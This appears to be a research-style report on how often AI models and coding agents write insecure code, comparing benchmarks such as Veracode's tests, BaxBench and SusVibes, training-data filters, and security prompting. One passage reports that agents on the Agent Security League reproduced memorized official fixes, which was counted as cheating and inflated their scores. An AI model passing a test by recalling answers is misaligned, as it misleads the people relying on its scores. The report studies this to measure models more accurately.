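In tests published in September and October 2026, models answering ordinary coding requests left a known type of security flaw in 38% of tasks. Coding agents are models running inside software that lets them read files, run commands and revise their work. The best-scoring agent in these tests left such a flaw in 57% of the working changes it made to large projects. Agents have improved considerably since 2025, but models have improved only slightly on ordinary requests. Researchers set tasks in which a flaw is likely, so neither figure is the share of all AI-written code that is vulnerable.

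### How researchers arrive at a rate

A program that sorts a list of names gives a model little chance to create a vulnerability, so researchers test models on tasks that people often get wrong, such as storing passwords or opening a file that a website visitor specifies. The resulting rate measures how often a model writes vulnerable code on those tasks, and it can change a great deal with the mix of tasks.

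The measured rate of vulnerable code also depends on how researchers look for flaws, because static analysis can miss flaws that an attack would expose. In *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make* (Ong and Vikati, 2026), two agents built web applications in 12 sessions. Several static scanners found nothing wrong with the code. Yet all 12 applications allowed unlimited password guesses, and two accepted program files as uploads even though the instructions allowed only two kinds of data file.

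A successful attack proves that a program is vulnerable, but a program that withstands it may still be vulnerable to other attacks. *BAXBENCH* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats a security rate based on attacks as an upper bound. Human reviewers can catch more vulnerabilities, but few studies have the resources for people to read thousands of programs.

Researchers must then decide which programs to count. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks. It produces 80 working programs, 30 of them without the flaw, and 20 broken programs, 15 of them without the flaw. The same run gives three different security rates:

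| What counts as a success | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| No flaw, whether or not the program works | 45 of 100 tasks | 45% |
| Works and has no flaw | 30 of 100 tasks | 30% |
| No flaw, counting only programs that work | 30 of 80 working programs | 37.5% |

The last rate is the most useful to a programmer whose tests have just passed, because programmers usually throw broken code away. Few headlines report it, but readers can calculate it when a study gives both the share of tasks with working code and the share with code that is working and secure.

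### The 40% figure from 2021

The usual starting point is a test of GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types. Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021), in *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, wrote 89 unfinished programs and asked Copilot for up to 25 ways to complete each one. They checked the results with static analysis where possible and by hand otherwise. About 40% of the 1,689 programs valid enough to check were vulnerable.

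The main experiment used 54 unfinished programs covering 18 types of flaw from MITRE's list of the most dangerous ones. Copilot's completions were vulnerable 50% of the time in C and 38% of the time in Python. Its top suggestion, which a programmer sees first, was vulnerable in 24 of the 54 cases.

Pearce and colleagues did not test whether the programs worked, so a useless program could count as safe. They looked only for the flaw that each task was meant to provoke, and gave unfinished suggestions the benefit of the doubt. These choices would tend to make their 40% rate too low. But they chose tasks in which the obvious solution could be dangerous, so the rate is probably far too high for Copilot's everyday suggestions.

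Some of the errors seemed to reflect outdated practices. Of the 20 programs written to register users and hash their passwords, 18 did so insecurely. Across the password tasks, Copilot often used MD5, a hashing method long considered unsafe for this purpose. Only 5 of 21 programs were vulnerable when the starting code already loaded bcrypt, a tool made for hashing passwords.

The surrounding code had an even larger effect in a database task. Normally, 6 of 25 programs were open to *SQL injection*, in which text typed by a visitor becomes part of a database command. When the researchers added a safe database function to the same file, none of 18 programs had the flaw, compared with 17 of 18 when the added function was vulnerable. A model that continues text in the style it finds would behave this way. The earlier experiment with 200 functions found much less copying, so the effect may depend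 on the model or on how closely the example resembles the task.

### Five years later, on Veracode's test

Veracode, a company that sells code scanning and other security testing, has published results from a standard set of 80 tasks since July 2025. The tasks are in Python, JavaScript, C# and Java, and the requests do not mention security. Veracode reports the security pass rate and whether the code compiles. Almost all of the code now compiles, but that is a much weaker test than whether it works.

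The average security pass rate for code written by models hardly changed in the first year. According to Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), it was 55% in the first report and 56% in July 2026, by which time the company had tested more than 100 models. Three months later, Veracode (2026) announced an average of 62% and called it the first meaningful gain.

| Published | Average pass rate | Best or newly tested model |
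|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 55% | |
| November 2025 | | GPT-5 Mini, 72% |
| July 2026 | 56% | GPT-5.5, 68% |
| August 2026 | | GPT-5.6 Sol, 70% |
| October 2026 | 62% | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, 73% |

The best score rose by one percentage point in a year, from 72% for GPT-5 Mini (Veracode, 2025) to 73%. Both models were tested on 80 tasks, so the difference is less than one task. The announcement calls 73% a record but gives the previous high as 68%, not 72%. The average rose by more, perhaps partly because each round tests different models. The October round tested 18 models, and the weakest scored between 44% and 50%.

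Bigger models were not much safer in the July results. Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) reports that models with more than 100 billion parameters averaged 53%, and medium and small ones 51%. Models built for programming averaged 51% and general-purpose models 52%. Reasoning models had a small advantage. Results varied far more by programming language, averaging 63% in Python and 30% in Java, although Java was the only language that improved steadily over the year.

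The type of flaw made the largest difference.

| Flaw | What goes wrong | Average pass rate, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | The program protects data with an unsafe method | 87% |
| SQL injection | A visitor's text becomes part of a database command | 83% |
| Cross-site scripting | A visitor's text runs as code in someone else's browser | 15% |
| Log injection | A visitor's text forges entries in the program's log | 12% |

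The 56% depends heavily on Veracode's choice of flaws. A test of only the two flaws with the highest rates would have produced an average of about 85%, and a test of only the two with the lowest about 14%. The four types also leave out many others, such as path traversal and login pages that allow unlimited guesses.

Between July and October, the pass rate for cross-site scripting rose only to 18%, and the rates for SQL injection and cryptography barely changed. Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, found that nearly all the improvement came from one type of flaw, which by elimination should be log injection. If all four types counted equally, the pass rate for log injection would have had to rise by about 20 points to lift the average from 56% to 62%. Vonk notes that Veracode's announcement does not give the number of tasks for each type, so this is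 only a rough estimate.

The 2021 results show how much the rate for one type of vulnerability can depend on the test. In Pearce and colleagues' programs, SQL injection was common (33 of 57 were vulnerable) and cross-site scripting was fairly rare (12 of 63). Veracode found the reverse. Models may well have become better at avoiding SQL injection, which has a standard remedy that programming guides have taught for years, but they are less likely to have become so much worse at avoiding cross-site scripting. The 2021 test may explain some of the difference, because Pearce and colleagues used only a few tasks of each type and counted a program as safe if it passed the visitor's text to a page-building tool that might make the text harmless.

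A new model can also improve in one language and not in another. In a follow-up test in August 2026, Veracode found that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 70% overall, two points more than GPT-5.5. Its Python score rose from 70% to 85%, but its JavaScript score did not change, and there was no similar gain in C# or Java. OpenAI reported that the new model was much better at finding and exploiting flaws, with its score on one test rising from 45.8% to 71.2%. That skill evidently doesn't lead a model to write secure code when nobody has asked about security.

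Veracode has a commercial interest in these results, and its press releases recommend its own products as the remedy. That is a reason to look for similar results from others, especially testers who run the programs and attack them.

### Attacking complete programs

Vero and colleagues built BaxBench, a test in which models write the backend of a web application, the part that runs on the server and handles visitors' requests. They wrote 28 descriptions of applications, such as a forum or a shopping cart, and combined each with 14 frameworks in six programming languages, which makes 392 tasks. A *framework* is ready-made code that supplies the common parts of an application. For each task, they run the finished program, check that it works and then attack it.

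One task is to write a calculator that works out sums visitors send. A model can do this in one line by passing the sum to a command that runs any code it is given. The calculator gives correct answers, but it will also run whatever instructions an attacker sends in place of a sum. An ordinary functional test would not reveal this, because it would only include sums.

At launch in 2025, OpenAI's o1 wrote working programs most often, in 62% of the tasks, but only 31% of its programs were both working and secure. For OpenAI's smaller o3-mini, 61% worked and 37% were both working and secure. Attacks therefore succeeded against half of o1's working programs and about 39% of o3-mini's. Across all 11 models, about half of the working programs were exploitable.

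BaxBench is stricter than Veracode's test in that its attacks cover an average of 3.3 types of flaw per application, and a program fails if any one attack succeeds. It also doesn't rely on a scanner to detect flaws. But the models it tested at launch are long out of date, so those results are better evidence that models' working code was often exploitable in early 2025 than of how secure current models' code is.

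The models also did worse with less popular frameworks, possibly because they had learned those frameworks from fewer examples. That would suggest the problem was too few good examples rather than too many bad ones.

### Agents working on real projects

Programmers increasingly give an agent a whole project and ask for a new feature. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this practice in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* with SusVibes, a set of tasks built from mistakes people had made in open-source Python projects. For each task, they found a past update that had fixed a vulnerability and restored the project to its state before the fix. They then removed the feature that contained the flaw and asked an agent to write that feature. The request described only what the feature should do.

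The projects' own tests check whether the new feature works, and tests from the original fix, which the agents cannot see, check whether it has the old vulnerability. Reference solutions average about 175 lines, in projects of about 236,000 lines.

SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet produced working features in 57.0% of the study's 186 tasks, the highest rate of any agent tested. Only 11.8% of its solutions were both working and secure, so about 79% of its working features had the vulnerability.

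One of them was a password check for Django, a popular web framework. The agent's version accepted and rejected the right passwords, but it returned immediately in some cases where the original did extra work to hide differences in response time. An attacker could time the replies to find out which usernames existed. Users wouldn't notice this flaw, and a test that only checked whether the right people could log in wouldn't detect it.

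Endor Labs, a security company, uses an extended version of SusVibes for a public ranking called the Agent Security League. The ranking covers models paired with different *harnesses*, the software that turns a model into an agent. Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* defines a "secure" result as one that passes both the functional and security tests, so the percentage of secure results is out of all tasks, not only those with working code.

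*GPT-5.5 Sets a New Code Security Record with Cursor, not Codex* (Plate, April 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 in the Cursor harness scored 87.2% for working code and 23.5% for code that was both working and secure. About 73% of the working solutions were therefore insecure.

Endor Labs later revised these scores because some agents had recovered known fixes instead of working out their own, and because the scoring had misread a few test results. The newer figures count a copied fix as a failure and leave out a few tasks with unreasonably narrow tests. Haynes (2026), in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, compares five combinations as of September 2026:

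| Harness and model | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |
| Codex with GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
| Claude Code with Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 44% |
| Claude Code with Fable 5.0 | 60.3% | 19.6% | 32% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.6% | 20.1% | 30% |

Fable 5.1 produced 156 working solutions, of which 67 were secure and 89 were not. Haynes credits Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra with raising the share of working solutions that are secure from about 30% to about 42%, but Opus 5 had a slightly higher share than either. The newest models' advantage over Opus 5 is that they complete more tasks.

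The secure share of 43% is a large improvement on Claude 4 Sonnet's 21% in the original study, and the changes in harness and scoring can't easily explain a difference that big. But a programmer who accepted every solution that passed the functional tests would still have accepted more vulnerable solutions than secure ones.

The share can be misleading when models solve different tasks, because a model that completes only easy ones may seem to write safer code. Zhao and colleagues therefore also compared four models on the tasks that all four had solved. Gemini 3 Pro wrote secure code in 21% of these cases, against 30% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though it was much better at writing working code.

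*AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026), a study funded by the security company Checkmarx, found a similar gap. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, completed between 83% and 95% of 200 tasks, but only 24% to 36% of their answers both worked and avoided the flaw being tested. An earlier generation of models had completed 44% to 61% of the tasks.

### Why 56% and 24% can both be right

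Veracode's average in July 2026 was 56%, while the best agent in the League's April table scored 23.5%. Some of the difference arises because the League always fails code that doesn't work properly, while Veracode's test can pass it.

That can't explain the whole gap. In the April table, 12.8% of GPT-5.5's solutions in Cursor did not work, and even counting all of them as secure would raise the score only to 36.3%. Veracode's figure is also an average that includes many weak models, while the League's is the best result in the table, so a fairer comparison would probably show a wider gap.

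The rest of the difference must come mainly from the tasks and the tests. Veracode tests for four flaws, two of which models usually avoid. SusVibes covers more than 70 types of flaw, and its tasks come only from features that human programmers had already implemented insecurely. Writing a safe version may also require an agent to understand how several files in a large project work together. Instructions don't explain the lower score, since the League tells its agents to follow good security practice and Veracode doesn't.

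Neither number predicts the results on a programmer's own project. Someone adding a small database feature in Python may do better than 56%, and someone rewriting the access controls of an old application may do worse than 24%. The trends are more informative than the levels because each series is designed to keep its method fairly steady. They show slow progress on Veracode's tasks and faster progress, from a much lower starting point, for agents on real projects.

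### How much of the rate belongs to the model?

A model can appear more or less careful about security depending on the web framework it uses. Ong and Vikati asked Claude Code (with Opus 4.6) and Codex (with GPT-5.4) to build the same application in two frameworks, FastAPI for Python and Next.js for JavaScript. Each agent built it three times in each framework, following six requests that added features one after another. The researchers then ran 33 tests on the finished programs, 25 of which checked requirements stated in the requests, such as refusing visitors who had not logged in.

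| Agent | FastAPI | Next.js |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 96% | 73% |
| Codex | 92% | 75% |

These are average scores on the 25 stated requirements. The two agents were within four points of each other in each framework, but both did much worse with Next.js than with FastAPI. Their Next.js scores also varied, from 56% to 92%, while each agent got the same score every time with FastAPI.

Ong and Vikati attribute about half of the gap to six tests of tasks that FastAPI's built-in components largely handle, such as checking uploaded files and controlling which other websites may use the application. Next.js leaves more of that work to the programmer, and the agents often did it badly. As in the earlier YAML experiment, the code was safer where the tools had safe defaults.

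On the other eight tests, which checked for protections that nobody had requested, Claude Code scored 41.7% and Codex scored 39.6%. Both agents always prevented path traversal but never limited login attempts, and only three of the 12 applications rejected a very weak password. With just three runs per combination, small differences between the agents mean little. But the missing limit on login attempts matches what Singh and colleagues found with five other assistants.

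The harness also affects the results. In the League's April table, GPT-5.5 produced working code for 87.2% of tasks in Cursor but only 61.5% in Codex. Its scores for code that was both working and secure were much closer, at 23.5% and 20.1%. For Claude Fable 5, the harness affected security as well. Compagna (2026) reported a score of 19.0% in Claude Code, and *Claude Fable 5, take two* (Compagna, 2026) reported 29% in Cursor a week later. Both harnesses ran the same model, so its training data cannot explain the difference.

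### Bad habits or hard problems?

The 2021 password results are the best candidate for a habit models learned from the web. MD5 was once a common way to hash passwords, and old examples of it are easy to find. By April 2026, Claude Code used bcrypt every time, and Codex used two other methods that Ong and Vikati considered sound. This error, like the belief that HTTPS makes a site honest, seems to have faded where corrections are plentiful. But the comparison covers only a few tasks and can't show whether better web examples or later training made the difference.

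Pearce and colleagues were sure that Copilot had learned from flawed code, since it had trained on so much unvetted code from GitHub. When all 21 of its solutions to one task in C were vulnerable, they suggested that much public code for running system commands had the same flaw. That may be right, but they did not examine the training data or count the flaw in public projects. The 40% figure therefore measures how often Copilot's code was vulnerable, but not how many of those vulnerabilities came from its training data.

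Cross-site scripting is harder to classify. To avoid it, a model must track where text comes from and where it ends up, sometimes in different parts of the program. Veracode attributes the low scores to this need for context. Tutorials that leave out the protection could also lower the scores, and an average pass rate can't distinguish between the two explanations.

Some of the League's tasks are simply difficult. One involves the compiler for the Vyper programming language. The compiler saved a list's new length before it had finished copying the contents, so later safety checks relied on the wrong length. Swapping the two steps fixed the problem, but every ordinary test passed in either order. A common web tutorial probably could not have taught this mistake. Fable 5.1 was the only model to avoid it, after spending about 90 of its 154 turns reading the code before it wrote anything (Compagna,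 2026, *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*).

The League has also produced unusually direct evidence that models reproduce public code in their answers, though in this case the code was secure. In *Recall, not reasoning*, Compagna describes solutions that repeated long comments from the official fix, sometimes including the vulnerability's CVE number, which the agent had not been given. Of 182 confirmed cases of cheating, 137 involved fixes that the model appeared to have memorized in training. Removing such cases lowered Opus 5's score for working and secure code from 46.4% to 32.4%, and Fable 5.1's from 41.3% to 37.4%.

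The lower scores are a better guide to how the models would do on new code, which has no published fix to remember. They may be slightly too low, since a model that remembered a fix might have found one without remembering it.

Researchers could use the same method to study the agents' errors. The original vulnerable version of the code in each SusVibes task was also public, so they could check whether the agents' insecure solutions repeat its unusual details. Frequent matches would be much stronger evidence than a high failure rate that the models learned these mistakes from public code. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

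## Do data-quality filters remove bad security content?

Published filters remove some bad security advice, but mostly by accident, because some misleading claims appear in the large amount of spam and sales copy they discard. Nearly all of them score how a page is written or what kind of page it is, rather than whether its claims are true. Filters for code check licences and duplicates but seldom look for vulnerabilities. In a small experiment that removed suspect code before training, only one of five test tasks showed any security benefit.

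### Duplicates and layout

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, released a large collection of web text called FineWeb along with the recipe for making it. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, describe how they built it from 96 snapshots of Common Crawl:

1. They extracted the main text of each page, leaving out most menus and boilerplate.
2. They removed adult sites, pages that were not clearly in English, and very repetitive or malformed text. About 36 trillion tokens remained.
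3. Within each snapshot, they looked for pages that were at least 75% similar and kept one of them at random, which left 20 trillion tokens.
4. They applied rules about layout. For example, they dropped a page if at least 67% of its lines were shorter than 30 characters, or if no more than 12% of its lines ended in punctuation. The final collection has 15 trillion tokens.

These steps catch keyword lists and broken pages, but not bad advice in ordinary sentences.

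Penedo and colleagues chose their own layout rules by training small models on text filtered in different ways. They kept the three rules that most improved the average score on eight general tests of knowledge and common sense, so "quality" meant usefulness for those tests.

Removing more duplicates made the text worse. When the researchers removed duplicates across all the snapshots, starting from the newest, a 2013 snapshot lost about 90% of its text. The remaining tenth contained more advertisements and keyword lists than the removed text, presumably because good pages tend to stay online and reappear in later snapshots. The researchers went back to removing duplicates only within each snapshot.

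FineWeb can include a page once for every snapshot that contains it, which could favour stale guidance. A 2012 article on password changes that stayed online could appear dozens of times, while a correction from 2018 could appear in fewer snapshots. Penedo and colleagues did not measure this effect for security pages, and it would not apply to Olmo 3, whose developers kept only the latest copy.

### Scoring pages for educational value

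FineWeb-Edu is a selection of pages from FineWeb. To make it, Penedo and colleagues had Meta's Llama 3 70B rate 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for their value in teaching schoolchildren. They trained a small classifier to imitate the ratings, ran it over all of FineWeb and kept pages that scored at least 3, which left 1.3 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens. Models trained on the selection did much better on school-style tests than models trained on FineWeb, scoring 57% rather than 46% on one set of science questions.

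On pages held back for testing, the classifier had an F1 score of 82%. F1 penalises both missed pages and wrongly selected ones. The researchers used Llama's ratings as the correct answers, so the score shows agreement with Llama rather than with teachers or subject experts.

Under its instructions, Llama gives a text up to five points, one for each criterion it meets. The table shows how the criteria might apply to a fluent VPN buying guide and to the terse text of a password standard. The last two columns are inferred from the criteria, not measured.

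| Point | What earns it | VPN buying guide | Password standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Some basic information on an educational topic, even among advertisements | Yes, it explains what encryption does | Yes, it sets out rules for passwords |
| 2 | Some educational content, even if superficial or disorganised | Yes | Probably |
| 3 | Coherent text that suits a school and introduces key concepts | Possibly, if it explains VPNs before listing products | Doubtful, since it assumes the reader knows the concepts |
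| 4 | Textbook-like material at school level, with little that is irrelevant | Unlikely, because of the prices and discount codes | No, it is too technical |
| 5 | Outstanding, easy-to-follow teaching material without complex content | No | No |

The guide would probably score 2 or 3 and the standard about 2, so the guide might pass while the standard failed. The guide's sales material would lower its score, but a false claim that VPNs stop phishing would not, because no criterion covers accuracy. Llama might still give a page a lower score if it detected an error. The criteria don't penalise all official text. NIST's explanation of why it dropped its old password rules is in ordinary prose and might score higher than the rules themselves.

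Experiments confirm that presentation affects these scores. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) compared 100,000 web pages with versions that a language model had been told to reword in an encyclopaedic style without changing the information. Three educational classifiers, including FineWeb-Edu's, gave the reworded versions higher scores on average. Roughly 5% to 7% of the pages were rejected in their original form but passed after rewording. These figures are approximate because the rewording may have introduced errors.

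Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also had students rate 100 pages by the FineWeb-Edu criteria. The students' scores averaged 0.77 points lower than a Llama model's. The classifier's leniency may therefore come partly from the ratings it was trained on. However, the researchers had picked pages whose scores changed a lot when reworded, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary pages.

### Pages that resemble a good answer

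Another influential filter comes from *DataComp-LM* (DCLM), a project for comparing ways to choose training text. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on about 400,000 documents. Half were examples of good text, taken from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers, and from popular posts on a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. The other half were random web pages. The researchers then kept the 10% of web pages that most resembled the good examples.

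The classifier works from single words and pairs of neighbouring words, so "A VPN will protect you from phishing" and "A VPN will not protect you from phishing" give it almost the same input. Nothing in its training indicates which is true. Both sentences might even raise a page's score, since they sound like answers to a question.

*Olmo 3* used a filter of the same type. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) identifies the assumption behind such filters, that a model will perform better if its training text resembles a small, trusted collection. Training on such text can improve general performance without making the model's security advice more accurate.

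A filter could also favour authoritative sites, which might give more accurate advice. Li, Fang and colleagues tried something close to this by keeping the top 20% of pages by PageRank, a measure of how prominent a page is in the web's network of links. The resulting model scored 26.1 on a combined score from 22 tests, compared with 27.5 without this filter and 30.2 with the classifier. Those were general tests, so a developer could not tell from the combined score whether heavily linked pages contain better security advice.

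### Newer filters

Developers still use these classifiers. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a model trained partly on FineWeb-Edu, and *IMU-1* (2026) describes one trained on DCLM pages that the FineWeb-Edu classifier also rated highly. Using both filters makes the selection stricter but adds no check on accuracy.

*CuraWeb* (2026) describes a system that gives each page separate scores for writing, coherence, completeness and safety, and rejects the page if any score is too low. This step cut the collection from 34.2 billion documents to 23.2 billion. The paper calls the four scores measures of "surface-level text quality", and none measures accuracy.

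*Gaperon* (2025), about a family of English and French models, describes a filter that does consider accuracy. The developers trained a small classifier on machine-generated ratings of 500,000 documents to predict an overall rating based on criteria that included factual reliability and credible sources. They began selecting English text with the documents the classifier rated high, which contained 1.9 trillion of 4.7 trillion tokens.

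This approach should help with false claims that the rating model can detect. It would help less with a myth that the model would itself repeat, and good writing might make up for poor accuracy because the classifier predicts only one overall rating. A small classifier also can't look up the current standard, so an article that recommended regular password changes and cited NIST's 2004 guideline might even seem well sourced.

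Choosing recent crawls only partly solves the problem of stale advice. The FineWeb-Edu text for *EngGPT2* came from snapshots taken from 2021 to 2025, which excludes pages that disappeared before the snapshots were taken. But a page written in 2010 and still online in 2024 could be included. The developers of the leading commercial models may have better ways to date or check pages, but companies often keep their filtering details secret.

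### How much marketing survives

Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, measured what kinds of pages the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM filters keep. They trained classifiers to sort web text into 24 topics and 24 formats, such as product pages and tutorials, and applied them to 200 billion tokens already cleaned with simple rules. They used each filter to select about 30 billion of those tokens and compared the results.

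| Format | Before either filter | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product pages | 11.5% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Spam and advertisements | 2.2% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| Listicles, such as "top 10" articles | 3.1% | 2.8% | 3.1% |
| Question-and-answer forums | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Technical documentation | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Encyclopaedia-style articles | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |

Both filters kept about 15% of the text overall. We can calculate from these shares that FineWeb-Edu kept only about 5% of the text on product pages and DCLM about 4%, so the filters remove a lot of openly promotional text. But they kept about 14% and 15% of the text in listicles, close to the overall rate. An article on the ten best VPNs would usually count as a listicle.

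The table can't show how much marketing remains in total. A VPN company's explanation of online privacy might count as a tutorial or an encyclopaedia-style article, and both filters increased the share of those formats. Some listicles also aren't selling anything. Wettig and colleagues did not count security pages separately, and they acknowledge that their categories do not capture factual errors.

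The effect on code advice is also mixed. Each filter increases the share of documentation, which should help, since Android developers in the earlier experiment wrote safer code with official documentation than with Stack Overflow. But DCLM also more than triples the share of question-and-answer forums, the category that includes sites like Stack Overflow.

The researchers also tested how much of each filter's benefit comes from choosing certain kinds of pages. They picked pages at random within each topic and format, but kept the filter's overall proportions of topics and formats. A model trained on this selection achieved 84% of FineWeb-Edu's average gain on general tests, so most of that filter's benefit came from the mix of topics and formats rather than from selecting the best individual pages. For DCLM, the figure was 35%. Wettig and colleagues suggest that DCLM's filter may pick up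 other differences between pages, possibly including spelling mistakes or factual errors, but they did not test this.

### What filters for code check

Code collections go through similar steps. The Stack v2, a public collection for training models, contains files with permissive licences or no stated licence, and programmers can ask to have their code left out. Its developers also made smaller versions by removing near-duplicates and applying general file-quality rules.

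Other filters select for well-explained code. *IMU-1* describes choosing Python files with a classifier for educational quality and raising the required score later in training. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) describes a filter for finding web pages about code, trained with software package documentation as its positive examples. Neither paper mentions a check for vulnerabilities. A well-explained tutorial for the flawed Node.js file server could plausibly score high, since several courses taught that code. Popularity would not be a safe guide either, because the original example was popular.

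### Known flaws left in the data

In *Cracks in The Stack*, Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025) checked whether programmers had since corrected the files in The Stack v2. They used World of Code, an archive of version histories from nearly all public open-source projects, to look for later versions of each file, including versions in other projects that had copied it. They then searched the programmers' notes on each change for words such as "fix" or "bug", and for CVE numbers.

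The study examined both the full collection of 583 million unique files and a smaller, cleaned version with 87 million. It estimated that about 10% of the cleaned files had a later version, and that about 14% of those had changed as part of a bug fix. A complete search of the cleaned version found 19,944 files that programmers had later changed while fixing a known vulnerability. The notes on these changes named 6,947 different CVEs.

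Many corrections were available long before the collection appeared in 2024. Half of the changes that produced later versions of files were made in June 2020 or earlier, so the problem was often that the collection contained an outdated copy of a file.

The 19,944 files are only about one in 4,400 of those in the cleaned version, but this is a poor estimate of how much vulnerable code it contains. Many security fixes don't mention a CVE number, and flaws that nobody has noticed aren't recorded anywhere. About 53% of the files appeared unchanged since their creation, so this method could not find any flaws in them. The method may also overcount, because a programmer who fixes a vulnerability may change several files, some of which were never flawed.

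Jahanshahi and Mockus show that the usual cleaning leaves known vulnerabilities in training data. They think it reasonable to expect models to reproduce some of these flaws, but they did not train a model to test this or measure how much it affects the code that models write.

### Training with and without flagged code

In *Taught by the Flawed*, Xia and Alalfi (2025) trained models to test the effect. They started with 113,811 Python functions from CodeSearchNet, a public collection of code with written descriptions. Its creators had filtered it for licence, length, documentation and uniqueness, but not for security. Bandit, a static analysis tool, flagged 6,965 of them (about 6%) for problems such as outdated encryption or passwords written into the code.

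The researchers trained one model on all the functions and another on the 106,846 that Bandit had not flagged. They used the same settings for both, then asked each model to write five functions that programmers often get wrong.

| Task | Model trained on all functions | Model trained without flagged functions |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt text with a key | Did not work, security impossible to judge | Did not work, security impossible to judge |
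| Look up a user in a database | Needed corrections, open to SQL injection | Needed corrections, used a safe type of query |
| Run a system command | Did not work, security impossible to judge | Did not work, security impossible to judge |
| Evaluate an expression | Did not work, security impossible to judge | Did not work, security impossible to judge |
| Load data from a file | Worked and was secure | Worked and was secure |

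According to the paper's abstract, the filtered model's code had "fewer security issues", but that difference came only from the one database task. On three tasks, neither model produced anything close to a working function. One answer to the system command task repeated the same two lines dozens of times. Each model received every request three times but gave the same answer each time, so the repeats added no evidence.

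A single difference between two models could easily be luck. Even if filtering had no effect, the difference would favour the filtered model half the time, assuming either direction was equally likely. In the body of their paper, Xia and Alalfi describe the evidence as weak. The answer to the database task did at least change in the way one would hope, because the unfiltered model inserted the username directly into the database command and the filtered model used a placeholder.

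Both models also started from CodeT5, which had already been trained on a large amount of code. Removing the flagged functions changed only their later training, so neither model had avoided insecure code entirely. The filtered set was also smaller and probably contained fewer examples of the riskiest tasks. A stronger experiment would train several models from scratch on each set and test them on hundreds of tasks. It would also train models after removing the same number of unflagged functions that did similar jobs, to separate the effect of removing flaws from that of having less data.

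### Removing, labelling or rewriting

A filter can remove only the flaws it detects. In the earlier comparison, static analysis found the expected weakness about a quarter as often as human readers did.

Suppose a training set contains 100 examples of a database query, 80 of them insecure, and a tool catches a quarter of the insecure ones. Removing those 20 leaves 60 insecure examples and 20 secure ones, so the insecure share falls only from 80% to 75%. A model that writes the most common version would still write the insecure one. The tool would have to catch more than 60 of the 80 before the secure version became more common.

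Filters also remove sound code when they raise false alarms. Xia and Alalfi acknowledge that Bandit wrongly flagged some functions, but they had too many flagged functions to check by hand. Most of the sound code removed this way probably comes from areas such as encryption and databases, where security tools raise the most alarms and models most need good examples.

Removing every bad example might also make a model worse at recognising flaws when it reviews code. Filtering advice could likewise make it worse at recognising myths, because a page that debunks a myth usually has to state it, and a crude filter might remove the page for that reason. This is plausible, but Xia and Alalfi tested only their models' ability to write code.

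Jahanshahi and Mockus propose replacing a flawed file with its corrected version where one exists, and suggest marking problematic code as high risk if it stays in the data. They also suggest using pairs of old and corrected files to train models to fix code. Replacement keeps an example of the task and teaches the safer way to do it. But the next version of a file may still contain other flaws or introduce new ones, so developers would have to repeat the process. Replacement also can't help with code that nobody has fixed.

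False alarms would do less harm with labelling than with removal, because the model would still train on code that a tool had wrongly flagged. The earlier experiments with source markers suggest that models can learn to use such labels, but those experiments did not test whether labels make code more secure. Developers would need to ensure that the model followed the secure examples when a user's request contained no label.

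Rewriting is riskier for written advice than for code with a known fix. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz note that some developers already use models to rewrite low-quality web pages as encyclopaedia-style text. A rewrite that keeps all the original information also keeps any false claims, and educational filters tend to score its clearer prose higher. To correct the claims, developers would have to check them against an authoritative source and check again when the guidance changes.

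## Do models give safer answers when asked for security?

Models often give safer answers when asked for security, at least when they write code. In a test published in October 2026, adding one sentence that asked for secure code raised a leading model's success rate from 25% to 46%. The model still failed most tasks, and when some older models wrote safer code, more of their programs didn't work.

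How much a model's answers improve when it is asked for security helps show why the original answers were unsafe. A request to "make this secure" contains no security facts, so if the model then adds a protection it had left out, it could already produce that protection but did not do so by default. If nothing changes, the model may lack the relevant information or fail to connect it to the task. An improvement after a detailed instruction is harder to interpret, because the instruction can supply the answer.

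### The Cobalt AI study

Dominik Blain and Maxime Noiseux, the founders of Cobalt AI, found that reminding models about security made little difference. For *Broken by Default*, published in April 2026, they gave seven models the same 500 requests and ran Cobalt's own detector on the resulting 3,500 programs. It flagged 55.8% of the programs overall, with rates from 48.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 62.4% for GPT-4o. The rate was 87% for tasks involving integer arithmetic, 67% for memory and 25% for cryptography. For 1,055 programs, the detector also calculated an input that should trigger the flaw.

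Blain and Noiseux ran a much smaller test of reminders. They gave each of five models 50 requests, then repeated them with an instruction to follow good security practice and guard against integer overflow. The average share of programs flagged fell from 64.8% (162 programs) to 60.8% (152). Mistral Large improved by 12 percentage points and GPT-4o by eight. Gemini did not improve, and Llama 3.3 produced one more flagged program. The rate for memory tasks hardly changed, even though the instruction named the flaw.

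Blain and Noiseux then returned 89 of the flawed programs to the models that had written them and asked for a security review. The models identified the flaw in 70 cases (79%). The researchers conclude that the models contain the relevant security knowledge but don't apply it when writing code.

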